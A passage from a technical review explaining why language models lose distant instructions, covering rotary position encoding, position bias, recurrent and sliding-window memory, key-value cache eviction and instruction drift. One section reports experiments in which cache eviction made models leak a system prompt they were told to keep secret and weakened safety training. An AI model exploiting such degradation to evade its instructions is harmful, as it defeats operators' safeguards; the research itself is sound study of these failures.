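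To test whether this matters, they trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on up to 4,096. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and defined a model's effective length as the longest text in which it found at least two of them. The model trained on longer sequences reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion.

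The number of examples at each distance accounted for the difference. Both models had seen about 100 billion pairs at a distance of 1,280 tokens when their effective length reached 1,280, although they had read different amounts of text. This is good evidence that the number of pairs seen at a distance matters more than the nominal length of the training sequences. But it comes from two small models, and a model that has seen more pairs at one distance has usually seen more at nearby distances.

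An and colleagues then tried replacing the neglected distances in finished models. Their method, STRING, leaves the text and the weights alone but changes the position numbers that RoPE uses for distant tokens. With a window of $L$ tokens, a distance $d$ of at least $S=L/3$ becomes

$$d'=d-S+W$$

where $W$ is a small constant, 128 in their tests, that keeps the nearest tokens the closest. In a window of 120,000 tokens, for instance, the model treats a token 100,000 places back as if it were 60,128 back.

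The table shows how well some of the models found the four hidden numbers when their windows were full. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Window | Ordinary positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1.3-billion-parameter model | 2,000 | 56.6 | 84.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8,000 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 52.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 66.0 | 95.2 |

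The average over all seven models tested rose from 67.8% to 85.7%. On a wider set of artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2-72B from 53.7 to 84.6. Scores rose less on more realistic tasks. On a benchmark that includes summaries, dialogues and questions about novels, Llama-3.1-70B's average rose by 11.6 points, but about 8 of those came from one task, looking up values in a long list.

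Dilution can't explain these gains, because the same number of tokens compete for attention before and after the shift. The models could use the information once its encoded distance was familiar from training. But this does not prove that the original distances were hard because of a lack of training on them. If rotary encoding itself works less well at large distances, encoding them as smaller ones should also help.

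This method would not help a model with a window of 128,000 tokens follow the French instruction, because the shift affects only distances above about 43,000 tokens. An and colleagues' explanation doesn't easily account for why such a model would follow an instruction less well from 20,000 tokens back. The models they studied also date from 2024 or earlier.

Later work has mostly repeated this explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates it in terms of the training signal, arguing that large distances contribute almost nothing to the error that training reduces if they hardly ever occur. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared a natural mix of document lengths with one that contained more documents close to the maximum of 128,000 tokens. The natural mix did slightly better, by 0.1 to 1.7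 points depending on the task. This complicates the simplest version of the explanation, because more examples of the largest distances did not help these models, which read images of pages as well as text.

A worse problem arises when an input is longer than anything in training. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that the slow pairs may not complete one turn within the training length, so a longer input rotates them to angles that never occurred in training. With a base of 10,000 and training sequences of 4,096 tokens, this applies to 18 of 64 pairs. Liu attributed the damage done by masked filler to unfamiliar jumps in position. A common solution, position interpolation, divides all the rotation speeds by a constant so that the longer input covers only familiar angles. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie show that this also makes nearby positions harder to distinguish.

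### Training for different kinds of recall

If training shapes what a model can retrieve, the same architecture should favour different parts of its input after different training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested this with tasks from research on human memory. Their paper is separate from the 2023 study with the same main title, which made the U-shaped curve famous.

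The experiment used three transformers trained from random weights: two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Every input was a list of 64 nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to output the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. The running span task required only the last one to seven nouns, and a combined task required both outputs.

- **Free recall:** All three models recalled the lists almost perfectly and tended to start with the first nouns.
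- **Running span:** Recall was best for the nouns nearest the end, which the task had asked for most often.
- **Combined:** The GPT-2 models remembered both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but started from either end.

The architecture stayed the same across the tasks, so training caused the differences. In a second experiment, models continued a fragment of a list of symbols. The U-shape appeared again when some fragments came from anywhere in the list and others mostly from near the end, and, as before, it was much weaker in the Llama model.

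The preference for the end is unsurprising because the running span task directly rewarded it. The preference for the beginning needs another explanation, since free recall gave all positions the same importance. Salvatore and colleagues suspected the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. They trained two other designs on free recall. A recurrent network, which also reads in one direction, favoured the beginning. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did equally well at all positions and was about as likely to start recalling from any of them. This supports their suspicion, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

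To test the role of attention sinks, they disrupted every layer in which a head gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8. This impaired free recall, most of all for the first noun, and the GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped curve in the combined task. Performance on the running span task hardly changed. Disrupting whole layers is a crude intervention, but disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions.

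Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U-shape reflects the demands of training and not a loss of information. The evidence is strong for small models and lists of 64 words, but it is much less clear whether pretraining on ordinary text places the same demands on a model, or whether the result extends to an instruction 20,000 tokens away. Better recall in the larger Llama model also suggests that recall from the middle drops only when a model lacks the capacity to meet every demand at once.

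### Position bias before any training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues for a more architectural explanation, because the U-shape is present before training. An untrained model's queries and keys are random, so each token attends about equally to itself and every token before it. In a 1,000-token context, all 1,000 tokens therefore influence the last one about equally after one layer.

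A second layer breaks the tie. The first token now reaches the last through every token in between, each of which has already absorbed some of it, while a token in the middle has only half as many intermediaries. Adding up the routes gives the first token 0.75% of the influence and the 500th only 0.07%. In a model with $H$ layers, the influence of a token at a fraction $x$ of the way through the text is proportional to

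$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

This advantage grows without limit towards the beginning of the text. The end has a different advantage, which comes from residual connections: each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If each of two layers keeps half of the old vector, the last token has about 25% of the influence, compared with 0.24% for the first token and 0.07% for the middle one.

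Chowdhury measured each input token's influence in real networks by how much the final hidden state responds to a small change in that token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model matched the predicted curve closely, and removing rotary encoding made almost no difference. Untrained GPT-2 models gave the same shape. So rotary encoding can't be the cause of the U-shape before training.

The curve also remained after training, and its valley deepened. In a fully trained Qwen2-0.5B reading 2,048 tokens, the most influential position had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential one, compared with 100 times before training. Chowdhury takes this to mean that ordinary training does not overcome the architecture, but training data that reward attention to recent words could also have deepened the valley. Chowdhury cautions that influence measured in this way is not the same as accuracy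 in finding information.

The calculation explains the beginning of the curve better than the end. In the two-layer example, only the last token has a large influence, and the token before it has slightly less influence than a token in the middle. In tests of real models, a much longer stretch of recent text has an advantage. According to Chowdhury, training spreads the last token's influence over the final 10% to 15% of the input. The broad preference for recent text therefore seems to be learned, which agrees with the results from running span.

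A system prompt can have more influence than text in the middle of the context and still lose most of its effect as the context grows. In a two-layer model without residual connections, the first token's influence after $t$ tokens is about $(\ln t)/t$. This is larger than the influence of any later token, but it falls from 0.7% at 1,000 tokens to 0.05% at 20,000. Xiang's bound on the trace of a prompt contains the same logarithms, because both calculations follow information relayed through repeated averaging.

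*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of explanation. It derives U-shaped curves from the competing effects of the causal mask, residual connections and position encoding. Its predicted rankings of positions correlated with those of trained models at 0.88 to 0.98. However, as Chowdhury notes, the paper takes the strength of the residual connections from trained models, so the predictions already include some effects of training.

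*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained models on data in which the answer tended to be at the beginning or at the end. Models with a causal mask and no position encoding could learn to favor the beginning but not the end, so their architecture limited which useful preferences they could learn from the data.

### The same training on different architectures

The largest controlled comparison, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), shows how much architecture matters when training is held constant. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then trained each on another 10 billion tokens in sequences of up to 64,000 tokens. All were ordinary transformers that differed only in details found in the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families.

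On the HELMET tests with inputs of 32,000 tokens, scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Four choices tended to lower them:

- rescaling queries and keys to a standard length, which limits how large the scores can get
- letting several heads share the same keys and values
- restricting most layers to a window of the latest 4,096 tokens
- starting with training sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

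The last of these is a choice about training rather than architecture. Most of these choices had little effect alone. Adding windowed layers lowered the score by about 1 point in a model whose heads had their own keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them. Rescaling did the most harm by itself. Removing it from the Olmo design, together with a related change to the order of operations, raised the score by 6 points.

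These differences barely showed up in tests on short inputs. Two designs can therefore learn a language equally well but differ greatly in how well they use distant text.

Bertsch and colleagues also varied the amount of long-sequence training for three of the designs, using 1, 10 or 50 billion tokens. All three improved with more training, so training on long sequences helps when the architecture is fixed. But the gaps between the designs stayed about the same. After 50 billion tokens, the weakest design still performed worse than the Llama design had after one billion.

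These models were lightly trained, and the tests again concerned finding and using information. Still, the results are hard to explain by training alone, and equally hard to explain by architecture alone, since each design did better with more training.

### Training finished models on long tasks

The content of long training texts matters as well as their length. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) notes that distant parts of natural documents are often only weakly related. Qwen's developers therefore added artificial tasks, such as filling a gap from the surrounding text or finding a paragraph by keyword or position. They also raised the base of the rotary encoding from 10,000 to a million, so it is impossible to tell from the finished model how much the data alone contributed.

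Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test of training's effect, because it usually starts from a finished model and doesn't change the design. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the more successful answers more likely. For *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 tasks with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. The tasks required finding a statement that shared no keywords with the question, combining facts from several documents, or solving mathematics problems whose numbers were scattered through a long text.

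The table gives average scores on seven long-input benchmarks, before training and after training on three datasets. DocQA-RL has about 1,600 questions on documents, and KeyChain has about 15,000 artificial puzzles.

| Model | Before | DocQA-RL | KeyChain | Xu and colleagues' tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.4 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 68.2 |

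Training improved performance in eight of the nine cases without any change to the architecture, but the gains were uneven and depended on the choice of tasks. On reasoning problems scattered through long texts, the smallest model's score rose from 69.5 to 82.1. On GraphWalks, which tests tracing connections through a network, training on Xu and colleagues' tasks raised no model's score by more than 2 points and slightly lowered one.

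Training on difficult mathematics could raise a model's scores on long inputs by making it better at reasoning generally, including on short inputs. A higher score on long inputs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that distance does less harm. To show that the drop in scores with distance had shrunk, the researchers would have to compare scores on the same problems at several lengths before and after training.

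*LoongRL* (2025) found a larger effect in older models. Its KeyChain puzzles hide the real question among many documents, and the model has to follow a chain of random identifiers to find it. This is closer to a distant instruction than most tests, because the model must find out what it has to do. Training raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 23.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.1 for the 14B model.

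The training inputs were only about 16,000 tokens long, yet the models improved on tasks of up to 128,000. Reinforcement learning therefore gave them no practice at the larger distances, although earlier training may have. The models learned to plan, retrieve the relevant facts, reason about them, and then check the text again. Writing the facts down brings them close to the answer, so the models may have learned to work around distance rather than to retain more over it. This procedure would help with the French instruction only if the model also looked back for standing rules before answering a question that doesn't mention them.

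## Models that compress or discard what they have read

A model can use a standing instruction only if it still has a record of it. An ordinary transformer keeps a record of every token, but recurrent layers, sliding windows and trimmed caches do not. In a model that relies on them, the French instruction can disappear before the user asks about London.

### How a fixed-size state overwrites itself

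Linear attention is one of the simplest recurrent designs. It uses the same queries, keys and values as ordinary attention, but leaves out the softmax and adds everything into one matrix $S$. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write the simplest version as

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad \text{output}_t=S_t^{\top}q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

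The matrix stays the same size however much the model reads. If all keys had length one and were perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one of them would return exactly the value stored with it. But at most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be perpendicular to each other, so any further keys must overlap with earlier ones.

Suppose "French" has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and a later English word has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. The state is then (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8). A query for "French" returns 11 instead of 5, because it also picks up 6 from the English word.

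Many newer models use the delta rule, which first removes what the state already returns for the new key:

$$S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^{\top}$$

With $\beta_t=1$, the state in the example becomes (9.2, 5.6). The newer entry, the English word, now returns exactly 10, but the older entry, "French", returns an inaccurate 9.2.

Other models have a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 at every step. If $\alpha_t$ were always 0.999, the French instruction would keep about two billionths of its strength after 20,000 tokens. At 0.9999 it would keep 14%. The model computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token, so it can learn to forget less while it reads unimportant text. State-space models such as Mamba use similar updates.

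### What must be lost, and what need not be

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit that applies to every fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ different values. Everything the model writes after reading a text depends on that state, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different outputs. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ texts of length $L$. If all of them are equally likely, the model fails to copy the text with a probability of at least

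$$1-\frac{2^{b}}{D^{L}}$$

To reproduce a sequence of $L$ random tokens exactly at least half the time, a model that keeps only a compressed state of what it has read needs at least $L\log_2 D-1$ bits in that state, where $D$ is the number of possible tokens. With 50,000 possible tokens, each random token takes about 15.6 bits, so 20,000 of them take about 312,000 bits.

Real states can be larger than that. Each layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has a state of about 130,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 2 million bits, in principle enough to hold the whole report several times over. English is also easier to compress than random tokens. And the model doesn't need to keep the report to follow the instruction, since recording which of a hundred languages to use takes less than 7 bits. The proof shows that a model must eventually lose some of what it has read, but it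 could still keep the instruction.

The order of the text affects how well recurrent models recall it. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to find a short sequence of letters in a longer string and output what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because they had to remember the whole string without knowing which part they would need. When the short sequence came first, they did perfectly at longer lengths and beat some of the transformers. A system prompt also comes first, so a recurrent model only has to carry the rule through the report. But these models were trained on exactly this task, while ordinary text rarely rewards carrying a rule across 20,000 unrelated tokens.

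### Copying and recall in recurrent models

Without such help from the order, recurrent models did much worse than transformers. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. They also compared pretrained Pythia models, which are transformers, with Mamba models trained on the same text. Mamba was slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, copied passages far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, and was better at looking up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

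The large Mamba models had enough bits to store these passages, so the counting limit does not explain their failure. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for other explanations. They first trained small models to remember pairs of tokens. Capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state, at roughly one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in it, while the number of parameters made little difference. A single layer with the state size of their language models learned to recall 3,442 of 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens.

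They then tested language models of about 340 million parameters on copying ordinary text, giving them the correct preceding words at each step. After standard training, the transformer correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in a 2,048-token passage, while DeltaNet, a recurrent model that uses the delta rule, predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to around 50%, about what it scored without having seen the passage.

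Training on copying raised this to 99.8%, with no change to the state or the rest of the architecture. After more training on longer passages, DeltaNet reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. So the state had room for the text, but standard training had not taught the model to use it. One reason may be that only 1.7% of the tokens in ordinary text complete a rare pair of words that has already appeared nearby, so the model gets little practice. But the extra training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text it had not seen before from 49.4% to 22.4%. Milder changes to the training data and objective improved recall with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

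The update rule also influences what a model forgets. In single-layer models trained to copy, those with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. Plain linear attention did slightly better on the first 16. The total number of tokens recalled was similar, so the rule mainly changed which part of the text the models retained. With 4,096 random tokens to copy, some gated models did much worse overall. Kimi Delta Attention, which combines a forget gate with the delta rule, copied 48.5% correctly, compared with 91.4% for plain linear attention, because many parts of its state never learned to stop erasing.

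These tests all involve reproducing exact text, and recurrent models may be at less of a disadvantage when following instructions. Lindqvist and Orvieto studied rare words that reappeared at least 512 tokens later. Recurrent models typically gave the correct word a probability 41% to 57% lower than the transformer did when the preceding word was the same both times, but only 2% to 18% lower when it was different. The transformer's advantage was largest when it had an exact cue to look up, and the London question offers no such cue.

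### Hybrids

Adding a few full-attention layers restores much of the lost recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of linear to full-attention layers in several designs. Purely linear models scored about 0.1 to 0.35 on a set of recall tests, and the full-attention model scored about 0.42. Most hybrids with three linear layers for every full one came close to or exceeded that score. Scores for predicting ordinary text hardly changed with the ratio, so a developer who looked only at those scores could choose too few full-attention layers.

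The full-attention layers need a query to look up the instruction, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) argues that the linear-attention layers build it. That may help explain why, in the experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, hybrids with an erased recurrent state could still name French as the required language but replied in English.

Further training can also damage recall that a hybrid model already has. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, took hybrids that developers had converted from transformers and trained them further on worked mathematical reasoning. HypeNet-9B's accuracy at finding a hidden item in 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. They attribute the drop to training examples in which each step depends mainly on the steps just before it, which trained the full-attention layers to focus on nearby tokens.

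They tested this explanation by restoring the old query and key weights in those layers and leaving all other weights as they were after training. On a harder version of the test, this raised HypeNet-5B's accuracy from 65.4% to 76.4% and preserved most of the gain in reasoning. The repair did not change the recurrent layers, so at least part of the loss came from which tokens the attention layers weighted most, not from compression in the recurrent state.

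### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer lets each token attend only to the latest $W$ tokens. Older text can still influence the answer through relay, because each layer can pass information up to $W-1$ tokens further. With $L$ layers, the longest possible reach is

$$L(W-1)$$

Mistral-7B has 32 layers and an attention window of 4,096 tokens, so in theory it can use information from about 131,000 tokens back. In *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, Assogba and Ren (2024) found that in practice it could retrieve exact information from only about 4,000 tokens back. They gave models a program containing a randomly named function that returned a random ten-letter string, which the models had to fill in at the end of the program.

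In programs of about 8,000 tokens, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, which have sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, failed when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens back. The models without sliding windows did well wherever the function was. When Assogba and Ren reduced Mistral's window to 2,048 tokens, it failed at shorter distances. With a window of 8,192, accuracy still declined at long distances but no longer fell to zero. The weights and programs were the same in each case, so the window caused the abrupt failure.

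Relay probably carries a simple rule better than it carries ten random letters. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested relay on an easier task. They limited five models to a cache of the latest 512 tokens, gave them a secret code followed by neutral text, and checked which of four possible codes each model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy when the code had just left the cache and when it had left eight tokens earlier.

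| Model | Code just evicted | Evicted eight tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

The models could no longer attend to the code, so the information must have reached them through later tokens that had attended to it. When DeLise and Cromelin instead had the models process only the last 512 tokens from scratch, accuracy was close to chance.

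In a harder version, the model first read an instruction identifying the marker that would precede the code. The marker and code appeared at least 512 tokens later. Once the code had also left the cache, Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta, was right 62.9% of the time and Mistral 39.9%. The other models scored near chance. The two best models were designed with sliding-window layers, so they may have learned to relay information during training, but they differ from the others in many other ways. The code was also never more than 256 tokens outside the window, far less than the distance in the running example.

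*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) offers better evidence that training with windows can improve retention. Hybrids trained with shorter windows were better at retrieval in texts longer than those in training, presumably because a short window forces the recurrent layers to carry more of the distant information. Still, information relayed through stacked windows weakens with each step, and according to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the windows' practical reach grows much more slowly than the formula suggests.

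Ordinary benchmarks can fail to show how much text a window discards. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) restricted a range of already trained models to the first four tokens and the latest 60. The models kept 99% of their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. But even with twice that window, Llama-3.1-8B found a hidden item in a 4,000-token text only 9% to 17% of the time. LoLCATs, a version of the same model converted with little training to a mix of linear attention and a window, found it only 0% to 4% of the time. Compressing old text is therefore not necessarily better than discarding it, at least after so little training.

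### Which instructions a trimmed cache loses

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) proves that choosing which entries to evict from a key-value cache is an NP-complete problem, so no known rule is both fast and always optimal. In practice, serving software uses simple rules. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention from later ones, and SnapKV uses the last few tokens of the prompt to choose which earlier ones to keep.

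The amount of damage depends on the task. *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026) includes results for the small model Qwen3-0.6B with KeyDiff, a method that compares keys with one another.

| Share of the cache evicted | Finding the right passage | Summarising government reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 20.1 |
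| 75% | 6.0 | 11.9 |

Removing a quarter of the cache halved the retrieval score but barely affected the summaries, which draw on the whole text and can leave out many of its details. An instruction is more like the passage the model has to find in a retrieval test, because the rest of the text rarely repeats it.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, measured the effect on instructions directly. They applied five eviction methods to Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. When a prompt had several instructions and StreamingLLM evicted little of the cache, Llama3 almost always followed a rule about which language to use. As StreamingLLM evicted more, compliance with this rule fell quickly, while compliance with some other rules held up much better. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the French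 instruction.

Chen and colleagues wrote a system prompt that first told the model never to reveal its instructions and then gave it an ordinary task. As the software evicted more of the cache, the models kept doing the task well but increasingly revealed their instructions when asked. At very high compression they revealed less again, because they had lost the text they were supposed to protect. When the researchers reversed the order of the two instructions, the models quickly got worse at the task instead.

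The eviction rules explain much of this pattern. StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV all tended to keep more of the later instruction. StreamingLLM does so by design, and SnapKV selects what to keep by how much attention it receives from tokens that belong to the later instruction. In these systems, an older instruction can be at a disadvantage even if the model would have used it had it been kept.

To test whether uneven eviction was the cause, Chen and colleagues made each method keep the same fraction of both instructions. They scored the result by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leaked text, with 40% to 70% of the cache evicted. StreamingLLM improved by 22 points with Llama3 and 18 with Qwen, while SnapKV improved by about 5 with either. H2O improved by only 2 points with Qwen, but by 11 when the researchers protected the sentence that told the model to refuse, so which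 words H2O kept mattered more than how many.

These prompts were short, and the experiments compressed only the system prompt, so they show an effect of order, not of 20,000 tokens of distance. Choosing which tokens to keep could be harder in a longer text. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, prove that when attention can pick out single tokens, a compression method can reliably beat random selection only by using information about future queries. Software that trims the cache while the model reads an English report has no information showing that the next question will need an instruction about French.

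Cache eviction can also weaken the effects of safety training. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that models became less safe when software evicted a large share of the cache.

### One vector at the end of a full cache

Even a model with full attention and an untrimmed cache predicts the next token from a single hidden state, that of the last token in the top layer. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers need glasses!* that information can get lost at this point.

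They asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero. By about 300 digits, it had started to answer "one". A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If a head attends equally to $n$ ones and a single zero, its output is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}=1-\frac{1}{n+1}$$

If an attention head attends equally to a string of ones and a single zero, it outputs their average, which gets closer to 1 as the number of ones grows. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has no value between about 0.996 and 1. With 511 or more ones, the average rounds to exactly 1 and the zero has no effect. Real heads don't attend equally, and each layer also keeps part of the token's own vector, so the calculation doesn't predict where a real model will fail.

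Barbero and colleagues prove a related result about two sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. Under certain conditions on the position encoding, the final hidden states for the two sequences become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow, and eventually they are indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision. The model then can't count repeated ones correctly. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied, as words do in a normal report.

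Their second result concerns how strongly an input token $i$ can influence the final vector $y_n$. Leaving out some details of normalisation, the bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i}\right\|\le C\sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } n}\;\prod_{\text{steps}}\bar{\alpha}$$

Here $v_i$ is the token's input vector, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the weight of one step along a route through the layers. If the weights along every route are small, the token can have little effect. Barbero and colleagues call this loss of influence over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks.

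Over-squashing is a poor explanation for the loss of distant instructions, because early tokens have more routes to the end than late ones, as in Chowdhury's calculation. Gemini was better at reporting a zero at the start of the sequence than one at the end. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) also criticises the over-squashing analysis for treating attention weights as independent of the input, which ignores a model's ability to look for relevant tokens. Models may also learn to limit the mixing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that attention sinks do this and are necessary for using long contexts well.

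Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states. They found no matching states in billions of comparisons in six models. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Barbero and colleagues can both be true, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and two vectors can differ by an amount too small to matter.

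Telling two prompts apart is also much easier than using what they contain. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a text from one hidden state of its last token, taken from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A measure of how many words the decoder recovered fell from 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts, though it recovered the general topic much better. One vector therefore stores exact wording poorly, but it doesn't have to store the whole report, because the model can return to the cache for each new token. An instruction such as "reply in French" also requires the vector to carry only a little information.

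### Compression and the hypothesis

State size and window width are parts of a model's architecture. A failure they cause supports the hypothesis's claim that compression matters, but not its claim that there are causes beyond architecture. DeltaNet's improvement on copying is better evidence for the second claim, because training changed how much the same state retained. Cache eviction is a cause outside both architecture and training, since the same model can follow an instruction on one server and miss it on another that trims its cache.

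In tests by Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed to use evidence that it could recite. Compressing or discarding context does not explain this failure, because the model has full attention in every layer.

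## How instructions fade over a conversation

Instruction drift is the gradual decline in how well a model follows an instruction over a conversation. Distance can contribute to it, because each message moves the system prompt further back, even if nobody pastes in a long document. Drift can also come from things that plain filler lacks, such as user requests that conflict with the instruction and earlier replies that the model imitates.

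### Two chatbots in conversation

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured drift by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds of one message each. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, each with its own system prompt. In one pairing, the assistant had to reply in French and the user had to sound joyful.

To test the assistant at a given round, they replaced the user's latest message with a test question, such as the one about London, and had the assistant answer again. This second answer never entered the conversation, so one test could not influence the next. A short program scored each test answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the probability, according to a language detector, that the answer was in French.

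The hundred system prompts concerned multiple-choice answers, the chatbot's character, the format of its answers, facts to remember and languages to speak. Some test questions made it harder for the chatbot to follow its instruction. For example, a chatbot told to be joyful had to describe its most disappointing experience.

In 200 conversations between speakers with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other speaker's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that speaker's messages. Li and colleagues concluded that this second instruction did not cause the drift, based on a run in which the other speaker had no system prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its system prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

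Llama 2 models accept only 4,096 tokens, so this drift appeared at a fifth or less of the distance in the running example.

### Attention that falls in steps

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing attention. They tracked its share of attention in 12 conversations and found that the share dropped sharply between the assistant's replies but stayed roughly level while the assistant was writing each one.

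Under simple dilution, the system prompt's share of attention should keep falling during a reply, because the assistant's own tokens receive attention too. For example, suppose a conversation is 500 tokens long, including a 100-token system prompt, when the assistant starts a 300-token reply. If a head scores all tokens alike, the share should fall from 20% to 12.5% by the end of the reply.

Li and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation, based on the tendency of a model's hidden states to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. They proved that in a simplified transformer, if the system prompt's vectors lie in such a cone and every layer keeps them there, the tokens the model writes will stay in or close to it. A user's text can introduce vectors that point outside the cone and widen it. But the proof doesn't cover attention weights. Tokens inside the cone still take some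 attention, so the system prompt's share could fall during a reply even in the simplified model.

Another possibility is that the system prompt's lead in score grows slightly as the reply gets longer. In the example, the number of competing tokens rises from 400 to 700, so the lead would need to grow by only $\ln(700/400)$, or about 0.56, to keep the system prompt's share constant. However, it is unclear why the lead would stop growing when the user speaks.

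The steps are easier to explain if the attention head gives high scores to the user's words and low scores to the assistant's own. A new question would then add many tokens that compete effectively for attention and a reply would add few, so the user's messages would be the main source of dilution. This fits the theories that count only high-scoring tokens.

The measurements are too limited to settle the matter. They come from a single attention head in LLaMA2-7B, not from the 70-billion-parameter model in the drift test, and Li and colleagues note that the curves show only that attention and adherence fall together. Their experiments with boosting attention to the system prompt, covered in a later section, are a more direct test.

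### Requirements and prohibitions

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether drift depends on the kind of instruction. Gamage ran 4,416 scripted conversations with 12 models from eight providers. In each conversation, the model investigated a fault in a web application. At turn 2, it read a file with eight rules. Three required it to add something to every response, and five forbade something. All eight concerned the form of the response, so a program could check them by matching text.

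After a few specific requests, the user only tells the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, which Gamage scored. Nearly every combination of model, depth and condition had 30 trials.

Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turn 5 and at turn 25, without any added material.

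| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
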